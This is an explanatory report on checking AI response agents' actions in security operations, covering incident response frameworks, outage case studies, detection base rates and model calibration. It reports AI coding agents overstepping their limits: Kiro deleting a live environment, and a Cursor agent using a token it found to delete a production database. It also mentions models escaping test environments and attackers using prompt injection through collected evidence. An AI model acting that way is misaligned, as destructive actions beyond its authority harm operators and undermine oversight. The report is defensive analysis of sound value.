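# Validation and verification controls for AI-assisted incident response in security operations

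## How AI entered incident response, and what there is to check

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Incident response is its work on a particular attack, from the first alert to the return of normal service. Some of that work is analysis, and the rest is response actions, which change something, such as isolating a computer from the network, disabling an account, restoring a server or closing an alert. SOCs have automated some of these actions with fixed programs since the 2000s. Around 2024 they also began to use response agents, which are large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that investigate an incident with software tools and then propose or take response actions.

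A wrong response action can stop a business from operating, destroy evidence, or leave the attacker in place while the SOC believes the incident is closed. Security tools have caused outages. Validation and verification controls check the action an AI system proposes before it takes effect.

### From alert to recovery

The most widely used description of incident response is in SP 800-61, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2012 edition divided the work into a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guide's third revision, replaced the cycle with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover ongoing preparation, while Detect, Respond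 and Recover cover the incident itself. The old cycle suited a period when incidents were rare and took a day or two to clear up. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the revision recommends that teams share lessons as they learn them, not only at the end.

An incident first shows up as an event, NIST's word for anything observable on a system, such as a login attempt. Monitoring tools filter events and raise alerts. Someone then triages the alerts, confirming that an incident has occurred and estimating how severe and urgent it is. Nelson and colleagues advise ranking incidents by factors such as how important the affected machine is, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the organisation could recover, rather than handling them in order of arrival.

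Responders investigate to establish the sequence of events, the machines involved and the root cause. Judging the size of the incident is among the hardest parts, and a superficial search can leave the attacker active on machines that nobody examined. Responders also have to preserve the data they collect and record where it came from, because the data counts as evidence even if no prosecution follows.

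Containment stops the incident from spreading, for example by quarantining malware or moving a compromised computer to a separate network. Eradication removes what the attacker left behind or used to get in, such as malicious files, breached accounts, and unpatched flaws. Recovery returns systems to normal operation. Delaying containment to watch the attacker gives responders more evidence, but it also gives the attacker time to reach other systems.

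This process already includes several checks that don't depend on AI. Nelson and colleagues expect an organisation's policy to state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and note that senior leaders may reserve decisions about critical services for themselves. Staff should inspect backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them, test a restored system before it goes online, and confirm with its owner that it works. The guide suggests considering whether to let tools perform some containment automatically, but firmly recommends allowing human responders to choose and perform containment by hand. In the May 2026 slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) noted that the third revision does not presume that defenders use AI, and set out questions for a possible update.

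### The tools of a SOC

Analysts do most of this work through three kinds of software. A SIEM (security information and event management) system collects logs and alerts in one searchable place, compares them with a baseline of normal activity and applies detection rules. It can mistake a harmless event for an attack (a false positive) or an attack for a harmless event (a false negative). According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), too many false positives is the more common problem, because teams tend to collect more data than they can write good rules for. Analysts then tire of alerts and miss real ones. Gaps in log coverage cause false negatives. For example, if an organisation forwards logs from only 10 of its 12 servers running Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and logins, events on the other two never reach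 the SIEM.

EDR (endpoint detection and response) is software on each computer that records activity and can stop processes or isolate the machine. Microsoft's documentation for its EDR product lists the actions available on a device, including running an antivirus scan, collecting a package of evidence, restricting which applications may run, and isolation. These actions are all on the same menu, although a scan barely disturbs the user and isolation takes the computer off the network.

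A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform tracks incidents and runs playbooks, which are response procedures written in advance for each type of incident. Playbooks began as instructions for people, but a SOAR platform can execute them by sending commands to other tools to quarantine systems, block traffic or revoke credentials. Automated response could therefore act on a mistaken diagnosis before language models were involved. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident and isolate it, and that poor analysis in a SIEM (security information and event management) platform carries over into the SOAR platform connected to it. It considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations without an established SIEM and an experienced team.

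### Who chooses the next step

AI first entered security work as an aid to detection and analysis. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trace this use through neural networks that modelled system logs in 2017. They place a qualitative change after 2020, when language models learned to work from a few examples, look up information and use tools. A model that could call tools could run an investigation and act on the result, as well as label alerts.

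Addington's workshop paper *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (February 2026) divides SOC automation into three generations. The generations' dates are rough, and they overlap in practice, since an AI system may well choose an action that a playbook then executes.

| Generation | Who chooses the next step | When | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scripts (2000s) | The programmer | Before the incident | Break easily; take no account of the state of the network |
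| SOAR playbooks (2015–2023) | The playbook's author | Before the incident, with branches for foreseen cases | Fail when an attack leaves the expected path |
| Response agents (from 2024) | The language model | During the incident, after each result | Invent facts; can follow instructions planted by an attacker |

A bare language model takes one prompt and returns one response, while an agent works in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as observing the current state, selecting an action, executing it and reasoning over the result to decide what to do next. Given an alert about a strange connection, an agent might query the SIEM for other machines that made the same connection, use the EDR software to find which program opened it, look up the address in a threat database and then propose isolation. A different result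 at any step could change what it does next.

This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it means a team can't review the steps line by line and test them beforehand, as it can with a playbook. An agent's sequence of steps does not exist until the incident is under way, so any check on it has to happen then, often within minutes. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents, published between January 2023 and March 2026, and concluded that the field has built agents that can act but has not yet limited their authority or made their behaviour auditable.

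Addington gives an example in which a single mistake leads an agent to shut down a domain controller, the server that handles an organisation's logins. The agent notices high processor use on the server and wrongly concludes that it is secretly mining cryptocurrency. No attacker is involved, and an administrator might legitimately use every command in the sequence. Addington recommends treating the agent as an untrusted proposer. The model may suggest any action, but a policy verifier, a separate program with fixed rules, determines whether the action runs.

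### Degrees of authority

How much a wrong choice matters depends on what the AI system is allowed to do. A system that only advises can summarise an incident and recommend isolation, but a person has to carry it out. A system that needs approval prepares the action and executes it once an authorised person agrees. A system that acts alone needs no prior agreement, and people learn of the action while it is running or afterwards.

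Published scales divide the range into more levels. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) has five, from 0 for manual work to 4 for agents that run most SOC functions with minimal human involvement. Level 2 corresponds to acting after approval. At level 3, an agent carries out defined tasks alone, and analysts step in only for exceptional cases. Level 3 is labeled "human-in-the-loop", which many readers would take to mean that a person approves every action, so the label alone is not a reliable way to tell what a product is allowed to do.

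The argument for letting a system act alone is speed. In a case that Microsoft describes, a user at QNET, a direct-selling company, opened a malicious file that abused a legitimate Windows tool to download more code. Microsoft's automatic system, which uses AI to correlate alerts, decided to isolate the device 102 seconds after two detections fired and finished isolating it 26 seconds later, with no analyst involved. An approval step could easily have taken longer than the whole 128-second response. However, this is a single success chosen by the vendor. Microsoft also states that it holds the system's verdicts to 99% precision, which would mean that about one in a hundred isolations hits a device that was not under attack.

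Addington argues against requiring a person to review every decision, because the agent would then be only a recommender system. An organisation can still require approval for some decisions by setting the agent's authority separately for each kind of action and each kind of machine. For example, the same agent could run scans and isolate laptops without approval, but wait for a person's approval before acting on a server. Products and official guidance differ on when approval is needed.

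### Validation and verification

Engineers have long divided checking into verification and validation. Lecture slides from UC Irvine, which take their definitions from a 1984 paper by the software engineer Barry Boehm, summarize verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" A bridge that matches its drawings exactly but stands in the wrong place would pass verification and fail validation. The international quality standard ISO 9000 defines both terms more formally. It defines verification, in the wording reproduced in NIST's glossary entry *verification*, as confirmation by objective evidence that something meets its specified requirements. Validation, as given in *Validation (glossary)* in SEBoK, a systems engineering reference work, is the same kind of confirmation that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use.

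Validating a response action means checking that the evidence justifies it and that it is the right action for the incident. Verifying it means checking before it runs that it meets stated rules, and afterwards that it had its intended effect. An action can pass one and fail the other. Suppose an agent isolates a laptop during permitted hours, through an approved tool, and with a complete record, but the supposed attacker turns out to be a software update server. The action passes verification but fails validation. In another case, the agent may correctly find an intruder on a payment server but be forbidden by company rules to disconnect the server without the finance director's consent.

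Security documents use the two terms more loosely. In the NIST guide, responders validate incident reports and verify restored systems, which fits the distinction, but they also "verify" that an incident has occurred, which is validation in the engineering sense.

NASA's systems engineering handbook describes verification as a programme that engineers carry out once for a design, however many flight units they later build, stopping to analyse the cause whenever a result differs from the requirement. A SOC can test its agent and its rules this way in advance, but not each individual action, because an action concerns a particular machine at a particular moment, rests on incomplete evidence, and an opponent may be working against it. The engineering model therefore needs to be adjusted to include a check on each action, although this gives the attacker more time to act.

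A complete check of a response action has to answer seven questions:

- Is the diagnosis right? The activity may be an attack, a fault or routine maintenance.
- Can the evidence be trusted? Attackers can write some of the text that a SOC collects, such as the browser name in a web request. If a language model reads such text and wrongly treats it as an instruction, the result is prompt injection.
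- Is the action allowed? The answer depends on policy, on the time and on the asset inventory, the record of machines, their owners and their importance (often called a CMDB).
- What else will it break? In one of Addington's examples an agent blocks the server that translates internet names into addresses, because an attacker is smuggling data through it. The smuggling ends, and the network becomes unusable.
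- Who agreed? An approval gate is a rule that an action may not run until an authorised person consents.
- Did it work? A tool can report success while the attacker keeps a second way in.
- Can it be undone? Rollback means returning a system to its state before the action. Staff can reconnect an isolated computer, but reinstalling one may erase evidence for good.

Validation covers diagnosis and evidence, while verification covers permission, approval and results. Side effects and reversibility fall under both, because they affect whether an action is the right one and because an organisation can write rules about them.

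### One proposal, two machines

At a hypothetical company of 2,000 people, the SIEM raises an alert because a laptop in the finance department and a domain controller have both contacted an internet address with a bad reputation. The response agent investigates, concludes that an attacker controls both machines, and proposes isolating them.

The two written proposals are nearly identical. Addington has agents submit each action as a structured record with the type of action, the target, a justification, references to the evidence and a rollback plan. Here the action and the justification would be the same, and the most important difference would be the target's name. That name doesn't show what the machine does for the company, so the information has to come from the asset inventory.

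If the agent isolates the laptop by mistake, one employee loses part of a day. In Microsoft's version, the device loses its network connections but keeps its link to the security service, so analysts can keep investigating and release it when they are satisfied. The isolation also expires after a time. Microsoft supports this kind of automatic isolation only on workstations.

The domain controller is a Tier-0 asset, a system that the others depend on. It checks passwords, applies security policies and keeps the directory of accounts consistent, and other machines need to reach it all day. *Automatic attack disruption*, a post on a Microsoft security blog (AvivSharon, 2025), lists domain controllers among the critical systems whose full isolation could disrupt business operations. If the domain controller is isolated in the imagined company, people may be unable to log in or open shared files,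 possibly including the staff handling the incident. A second, healthy domain controller would reduce the disruption, so the damage also depends on how the company built its network.

Leaving the server alone is also risky. A domain controller stores password data for every account, and Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that intruders breach a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks. In more than 35% of cases, a domain controller is the main machine from which the ransomware spreads. The agent's suspicion is therefore quite plausible, but it could be wrong for a reason that does not apply to the laptop. Many domain controllers look up internet names for other computers, so this one may have contacted the address only because of a lookup request from the laptop.

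The same evidence can justify isolating the laptop but not the domain controller. Let p be the probability that an attacker controls the machine, L the loss that isolation would prevent in that case, and C the disruption that isolation causes whether or not the diagnosis is right, with L and C measured in working days. Isolation is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, or when p is greater than C / L. As an invented example, if C is 1 and L is 50 for the laptop, the threshold is 2%. For the domain controller, a day without logins for 2,000 people gives a C of 2,000, and a week of ransomware gives an L of 10,000, so the threshold is 20%. An agent that is 10% sure an attacker controls the machine should therefore isolate the laptop but not the domain controller.

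Besides isolating the server or leaving it alone, a third option is to lower C by using a less disruptive measure. The blog post by AvivSharon announced a form of containment that blocks only the network functions an attacker is using on a critical server and keeps its essential services running. If such a measure caused 100 working days of disruption and stopped the attacker equally well, the threshold for the domain controller would fall from 20% to 1%. The agent in the example proposed full isolation for both machines, and a check that could only approve or reject its proposals could not produce the better action.

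## Response actions that caused damage for want of a check

In most of the well-documented cases of damage, a person or a fixed program chose the action, not a language model. These cases are still relevant to AI because a response agent sends its commands through the same administrative tools, and a tool that lets an employee disable the wrong service will let an agent do so too.

### Two outages at Cloudflare

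On 6 February 2025, a Cloudflare employee was handling a report about a phishing site hosted on R2, the company's file storage service. The employee should have disabled the storage area that held the site, but instead disabled the R2 Gateway, which handles every customer's requests to R2 (Cloudflare, 2025).

Every operation on R2 failed for 59 minutes, from 08:14 to 09:13 UTC, as did services that depend on it, such as video and image uploads. Customers lost no stored files, but some of the jobs that deliver logs to R2 dropped up to 13.6% of their data, which a security team might have needed as evidence.

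More than half of the outage came after the engineers found the cause at 08:42. Four minutes later they tried to switch the gateway back on, but their administrative tool was down because it relied on R2. They had no direct way to reverse the action, so they had to call in an operations team with deeper access to the system.

Cloudflare runs some of its own services in ordinary customer-style accounts, and its abuse-report system had no rule to recognise those accounts and refuse to disable them. The company added that rule first, and removed the disabling function from the screen staff use to review abuse reports. It also began restricting the function to a smaller group of senior staff and requiring a second person's approval for unusual uses. According to the post-mortem, the aim was to stop relying on training or process to prevent such errors.

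Cloudflare (2025) described an outage on 5 December 2025 that began with an urgent security fix. Researchers had disclosed a critical flaw in React Server Components, software that many websites use. To detect attacks on it, engineers increased the amount of each web request that Cloudflare's firewall holds in memory for inspection, from 128 KB to 1 MB. While releasing this change gradually, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off through a different system, which sends changes to every server within seconds.

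Turning off the tool exposed an old bug in one version of Cloudflare's software. Websites accounting for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves returned errors for about 25 minutes. The engineers had followed the standard procedure for switching off a rule, which had worked several times before but had never been used on a rule of this type, so checking that they had followed it would not have caught the problem.

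The missing check was a gradual release of the second change. Cloudflare already knew of the gap because another security change had spread through its whole network on 18 November and caused a longer outage. It had started building safer releases for such changes but had not finished. After the December outage, it restricted all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them. Cloudflare later reported completing the work that would have prevented both outages.

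### A validator that checked the wrong thing

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a file of new rules for recognising attacks to Windows computers running Falcon, its EDR software, and the computers crashed. More than 8 million went into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The file was a detection update, not a response to a particular incident, but the case is relevant here because an automatic check had passed the file.

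CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the written definition for this type of rule, which listed 21 input fields, and the program on each computer, which supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as every rule had a wildcard ("match anything") in the 21st field, because the program then never read that field. The tests used wildcards there, and so did the rules CrowdStrike released in March and April. One of the rules in the July file required a specific value in that field, so the program tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, reached memory it was not allowed to use, and crashed Windows.

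A program called the Content Validator checked the file against the written definition and passed it, because both assumed 21 fields. But the definition was wrong about the software on customers' machines, so the file had passed verification against a false specification. Loading the file on a single test machine would probably have revealed the fault, because the crash came as soon as Windows next sent the software the relevant kind of notification.

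CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2024) had attributed the release of the file to a bug in the validator. The full analysis also found that no check had compared the two counts when CrowdStrike built the software, that the program did not check whether it was reading past the end of the list, and that CrowdStrike released the new rules without staging them.

About 99% of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. CrowdStrike added the check against reading past the end of the list on 25 July and the comparison of the counts on 27 July, and promised an improved validator by 19 August. It also began testing every new set of rules, releasing it in stages with a pause to look for problems, and letting customers choose when to accept it. People wrote the rules and an automatic system distributed them. CrowdStrike stresses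 that such rules are separate from the AI models in its product.

### Automatic responses to false alarms

In April 2025, a precaution taken by Microsoft led Entra ID, the service that handles logins for Microsoft 365, to lock users out of their accounts. On 18 April, Microsoft discovered that its internal logs contained some users' refresh tokens, which are credentials that keep a person signed in, and staff cancelled the tokens to be safe. According to Microsoft's statement to customers, the cancellation inadvertently generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked, although Microsoft had no sign that anyone had misused the tokens. Entra then automatically blocked accounts because of the alerts.

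*An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) traces one lockout through the audit log. Shortly after 05:00 UTC on Saturday 19 April, an internal Microsoft process installed a new component in the customer's system. Within about a minute the component forced the user to sign in again, and Entra listed the account as risky because of "leaked credentials". Resetting the password restored access.

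Many organisations reported lockouts, some for several accounts, but the scale is uncertain because Microsoft's statement gives no total. The statement places the alerts between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April, a day later than the audit log does. Staff chose to cancel the tokens, and automation with fixed rules blocked the accounts. The alerts resulted from Microsoft's own clean-up, and the accounts were blocked without a check for evidence of a real leak. Microsoft corrected the logging but announced no change in its statement to how cancelling tokens raises alerts.

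A similar failure occurred at SentinelOne, another maker of EDR software, on 2 February 2026, when another company's list of safe and harmful files rated a harmless file as harmful. IsDown's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026), which reproduces SentinelOne's notice, gives the duration as about four hours. Customers in several regions received false alerts, but the software cut machines off from the network only for customers who had turned on automatic enforcement. The repair, described in SentinelOne's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026), was to correct the rating and set every installation to accept the file.

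Correcting a mistaken diagnosis does not always reverse the action taken. In May 2026 Microsoft's antivirus software misidentified an updated Kaseya program as malware and quarantined it. Administrators use the program to manage computers remotely, and its removal took devices offline. Microsoft had corrected the detection by 20 May, but Kaseya (2026) reported that day that it was still investigating how to restore the affected devices. The supplier of the quarantined software can also contribute to the error. In another case, SentinelOne and other products quarantined a network scanning tool that Liongard distributed. Liongard's *Incident Review* (2025) attributes the quarantine to the way Liongard had packaged the tool with an update.

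Automatic containment can also do damage when the diagnosis is right. An article reposted on longform.social describes a research paper by Enriquez about an incident in the spring of 2025. An employee entered a password on a phishing site, and within minutes Microsoft's Defender software disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. Enriquez uses the incident to show how containment can disrupt an organisation when software acts on an alert threshold without consistently accounting for the effect on the wider system. An estimate of the side effects might have helped, whereas a better check of the diagnosis would not have, because the attack was real.

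### Language models that chose a harmful fix

The best-known case of an AI agent causing an outage during operations work is disputed. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises what four people told the Financial Times. They said Kiro chose to delete and recreate the whole environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. They also said Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and the change did not need a second person's approval.

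Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. It received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and said that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

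The two accounts disagree about what to call the cause and may disagree about the duration, for which Amazon gave no figure. They are compatible on what happened, which is that a language model apparently chose the action and overly broad permissions allowed it. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which concedes that they were involved, and The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* quotes its explanation that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon's fixes included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, but The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

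Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about a second outage, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said the incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

The facts are clearer in a case from April 2026 because the hosting company published its own account. PocketOS, a small software business, kept its live database on a storage volume hosted by Railway. An AI coding agent deleted the volume as a step towards fixing an unrelated problem. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send the delete command directly to Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April and identifies the agent as Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's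 Claude Opus 4.6.

The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway offers tokens restricted to a single project. The command also took effect at once, while the same deletion through Railway's website would have been delayed 48 hours, during which the user could cancel it. The backups seemed to have disappeared too, and PocketOS at first believed the data was lost. Railway later recovered it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to direct commands, delayed the deletion of backups, and promised to make the scope of each token clearer.

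Railway also has its own agent, which is supposed to hold every destructive change until the user has reviewed it. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), a customer reported that this agent had erased a database while looking into a crash. An automatic reply noted that the screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded", so the agent had proposed a harmful fix but the review step had kept it from taking effect. Another post, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* (johanstivenrengifo), reported that the agent had deleted a database and its disk when asked to analyse a connection error. The customer later marked the post as solved without a public explanation, so it may describe a real deletion or the same misunderstanding.

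The agents in these cases were all doing software or operations work, and no attacker was involved. The pattern would be dangerous in security work too, where an agent may have good reason to delete, rebuild or disconnect something.

### What the lack of public cases means

As of December 2026, no known public case shows a language-model response agent causing a major outage while handling a security incident. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026), a post by a reliability specialist, treats such an event as still to come. Hochstein expects agents to handle many problems well until they meet one too complex for them, then make it worse by trying to repair it. The people who take over would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did, possibly while the agents are still acting.

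The AI incidents that drew the most attention in 2026 happened during evaluations, not incident response. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others got out of test environments or entered other companies' systems. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, which suggests that the Amazon and Railway cases are not isolated. However, Cyera sells products to control such agents, and its count is not specific to incident response.

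The absence of a public case doesn't show that none occurred, because some failures may never be disclosed. Cloudflare and CrowdStrike published detailed reports of outages that their customers had already noticed. If an agent wrongly isolated a bank's internal servers, the bank might not disclose it. The Kiro case became known because employees spoke to a newspaper, and the PocketOS case because a post spread on social media. Even a failure that affects customers may leave little official record. During the Entra lockouts, at least one affected customer saw nothing about the problem on Microsoft's service health page, and others got Microsoft's explanation through the support desk.

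Amazon classed its outage as a failure of access control, so anyone counting outages that companies attribute to AI would leave it out. Conversely, readers of a headline about an AI outage may overlook the permissions that made it possible.

Agents may also have caused few outages because few of them can change anything. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in the service behind Kiro. In one case, it produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on duty decided what to do. The agent only read data in 96.9% of its tool calls. This is one team's practice, but if it is common, most response agents have had little opportunity to cause an outage.

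A long outage of a major public service caused by a response agent would probably have come to light. Companies do not publish how many actions their agents take, so the record is not enough to determine how often agents choose harmful actions or whether they do so more often than people.

### A device left online for 58 hours

Checks on response actions can't prevent damage caused by failing to act. On 22 March 2023, an employee of Capita, a British outsourcing company, unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated the incident. Its *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) reports that a high-priority alert appeared within 10 minutes and some automatic action followed at once, but Capita did not quarantine the device for 58 hours. Morning Star's *Capita fined £14m for data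 failures* reports that it should have done so within one hour.

During those hours the attacker moved into other systems. The attacker took almost a terabyte of data and then deployed ransomware, and Capita did not fully restore its systems until mid-June, according to RPC's *Capita fined £14m after cyber attack triggered by compromised employee device*. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) reports that 6,656,037 people had their data stolen.

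The alert was correct, and the right response would have interrupted only one employee's work. By comparison, Microsoft's automatic system isolated the device at QNET in about two minutes. Capita's delay was part of a pattern, as it had consistently missed its own targets for responding to alerts since at least September 2022. It lacked an effective way to check that someone had acted on an urgent alert in time and, if nobody had, to pass the alert to someone else or quarantine the device automatically.

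### Which check would have stopped each case

The table lists, for each main case, the check that would most directly have prevented the damage, judging by the cause and any fix the operator announced.

| Missing check | Case | What chose the action |
|---|---|---|
| Is the alert supported by independent evidence? | Entra lockouts, 2025 | Fixed automation, after staff cancelled tokens |
| | SentinelOne quarantines, 2026 | Fixed automation |
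| | Kaseya program quarantined, 2026 | Fixed automation |
| Is the target one that nobody may disable? | Cloudflare R2, February 2025 | A person |
| What else will the action disrupt? | Enriquez's phishing case, 2025 | Fixed automation |
| Does the change work on a few machines first? | CrowdStrike, 2024 | People; automatic distribution |
| | Cloudflare, December 2025 | People; automatic distribution |
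| Does the user or agent have only the permissions it needs? | AWS and Kiro, 2025 | A language model, by the Financial Times account |
| | PocketOS, 2026 | A language model |
| Has anyone acted on the alert in time? | Capita, 2023 | People, by not acting |

Some cases fit in more than one row. A second person's approval might have stopped the deletions at AWS and PocketOS, and a 48-hour delay would have made the PocketOS deletion harmless. In the R2 case, approval would have helped only if the second person noticed that the target was the gateway, while a rule against disabling Cloudflare's own services would have worked even if nobody noticed.

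Most of these checks don't depend on who or what chose the action. A policy verifier with a list of protected services would have blocked the R2 command whether it came from an employee, a script or a language model. A better model might have avoided the deletion at PocketOS, but it would not have changed the token's permissions or the lack of an undo.

The checks take different amounts of time, which matters because of cases like Capita's. Looking up a target in a list of protected services or limiting a token in advance adds almost nothing to the response time. Asking for approval can take minutes or hours, depending on who is available. A staged release is deliberately slow because someone has to watch the first machines before the change reaches the rest. CrowdStrike had designed its rule updates to protect customers against new attacks quickly, but after the outage it accepted a delay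 on every update. A SOC that isolates a single employee's device has much less reason to wait.

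## Checking the diagnosis before acting on it

A SOC can tolerate isolating one employee's laptop by mistake, but not hundreds of such mistakes a day. Even an accurate detector can make that many when almost all the alerts it judges are harmless.

### Why an accurate detector is usually wrong

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, each about a different machine, and 10 of them come from real attacks. A detector flags 99% of the alerts from real attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If the SOC isolates every flagged machine, it will isolate about 10 compromised machines and 100 healthy ones (1% of 9,990). About 91% of the isolations will be wrong, even though the detector classifies 99% of the alerts correctly.

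The cause is the low base rate, meaning that real attacks make up a small share of all alerts. The figure of 10 in 10,000 is invented but plausible. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) states that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day and that only a negligible fraction correspond to confirmed compromises.

A real agent does worse in this calculation. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built by Amazon Web Services on 794 simulated cloud incidents and false alarms. The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. Since 60% of the test cases were attacks, 84% of its attack verdicts were right. With 10 attacks in 10,000 alerts, the same error rates would produce about 10 correct isolations and 2,660 wrong ones. By the paper's figures, human analysts recognise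 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms, so they would do no better. The calculation probably overstates the number of wrong isolations for both, since the test's false alarms were designed to look suspicious.

Microsoft's target of 99% precision for automatic isolation is therefore much stricter than 99% accuracy. To meet it at this base rate, a system could wrongly flag at most about one in 100,000 harmless alerts.

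Further evidence can raise the probability that a flagged alert is an attack. Before the detector runs, the odds that an alert is an attack are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies the odds by 99 (99% divided by 1%), which brings them to about 1 to 10. A second piece of evidence of the same strength would multiply them by 99 again, to about 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. This works only if the second source's errors are independent of the first's, so running the same detector again on the same data adds nothing.

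### The threshold for acting

How much evidence is enough depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, D the damage that the action prevents if it is, and C the cost of acting if it is not. Acting gains D with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it pays when:

p × D > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + D)

This restates the earlier rule with D as the benefit minus the disruption, so the thresholds are still 2% for the laptop and 20% for the domain controller.

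A flag from the 99% detector has about a 9% chance of being correct, which is high enough to justify isolating the laptop but not the domain controller. A positive verdict from the Amazon agent would have a 0.4% chance of being correct, which is too low to justify isolating either machine.

A threshold of 2% means accepting up to 49 wrong isolations for each correct one. The formula weights every mistake equally, but isolating the fiftieth laptop may do more harm than isolating the first if the help desk is already overwhelmed. A SOC therefore also needs a limit on the total number of automatic actions.

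### Why a model's confidence is not p

An agent's stated confidence can serve as p only if it is calibrated. For example, of the alerts it rates as 80% likely to be attacks, about 80% should turn out to be attacks.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured calibration on 100 programming tasks. Each model reviewed finished work by an agent built on the same model and estimated the chance that it was correct. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but only 22% of the work was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 73% when 35% was correct, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 61% when 27% was correct. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence with three methods of eliciting estimates, and suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it.

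An uncalibrated score can still be useful. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026), a paper on models that extract facts from threat reports, distinguishes consistency, ranking and calibration. An agent is consistent if it gives the same verdict every time, even a wrong one. It ranks well if attacks tend to get higher scores than harmless alerts, which is enough to decide which alerts an analyst should read first. A score needs to be calibrated only if it will be compared with a threshold such as 2% or 20%.

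A team can recalibrate a model's confidence scores using past cases. One common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve to past scores and outcomes, then converts each new score to the value on the curve. In an experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, it reduced the average gap between GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence and its success rate from 42 percentage points to 1. However, it could not improve the ranking of the scores. Given one success and one failure, the model scored the success higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its recalibrated scores would therefore be right on average but would barely separate good work from bad.

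Recalibration also has to use the same kind of confidence score throughout. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's probabilities for its next words may be well calibrated when the confidence it states in writing is not, or the reverse.

The probability that an alert is an attack also depends on the base rate. Suppose a team calibrates an agent on a test set in which 18% of alerts are attacks, and the agent gives one alert an 80% probability of being an attack. In a SOC where 0.1% of alerts are attacks, the same evidence would mean a probability of 1.8%, too low to justify isolating even the laptop. A SOC therefore has to calibrate the agent on its own alerts, which is slow when few of them are attacks.

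### Five ways to investigate an alert

The probability also depends on what evidence the agent collects. To study this, Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, which replays four days of recorded activity from a company network under a simulated attack into a working SIEM. The agent receives only one alert. It can search for related alerts, look up a user or address, count alerts over time and look for unusual patterns. It must then escalate the alert to an analyst or close it.

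The test used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. It applied five common methods of organising an agent's reasoning to every alert, all with GPT-4.1 and the same search tools.

| Method | Procedure | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen after seeing the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
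| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, then a critique and revision of its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, then checking questions that the model writes and answers itself | 158 (70.2%) |

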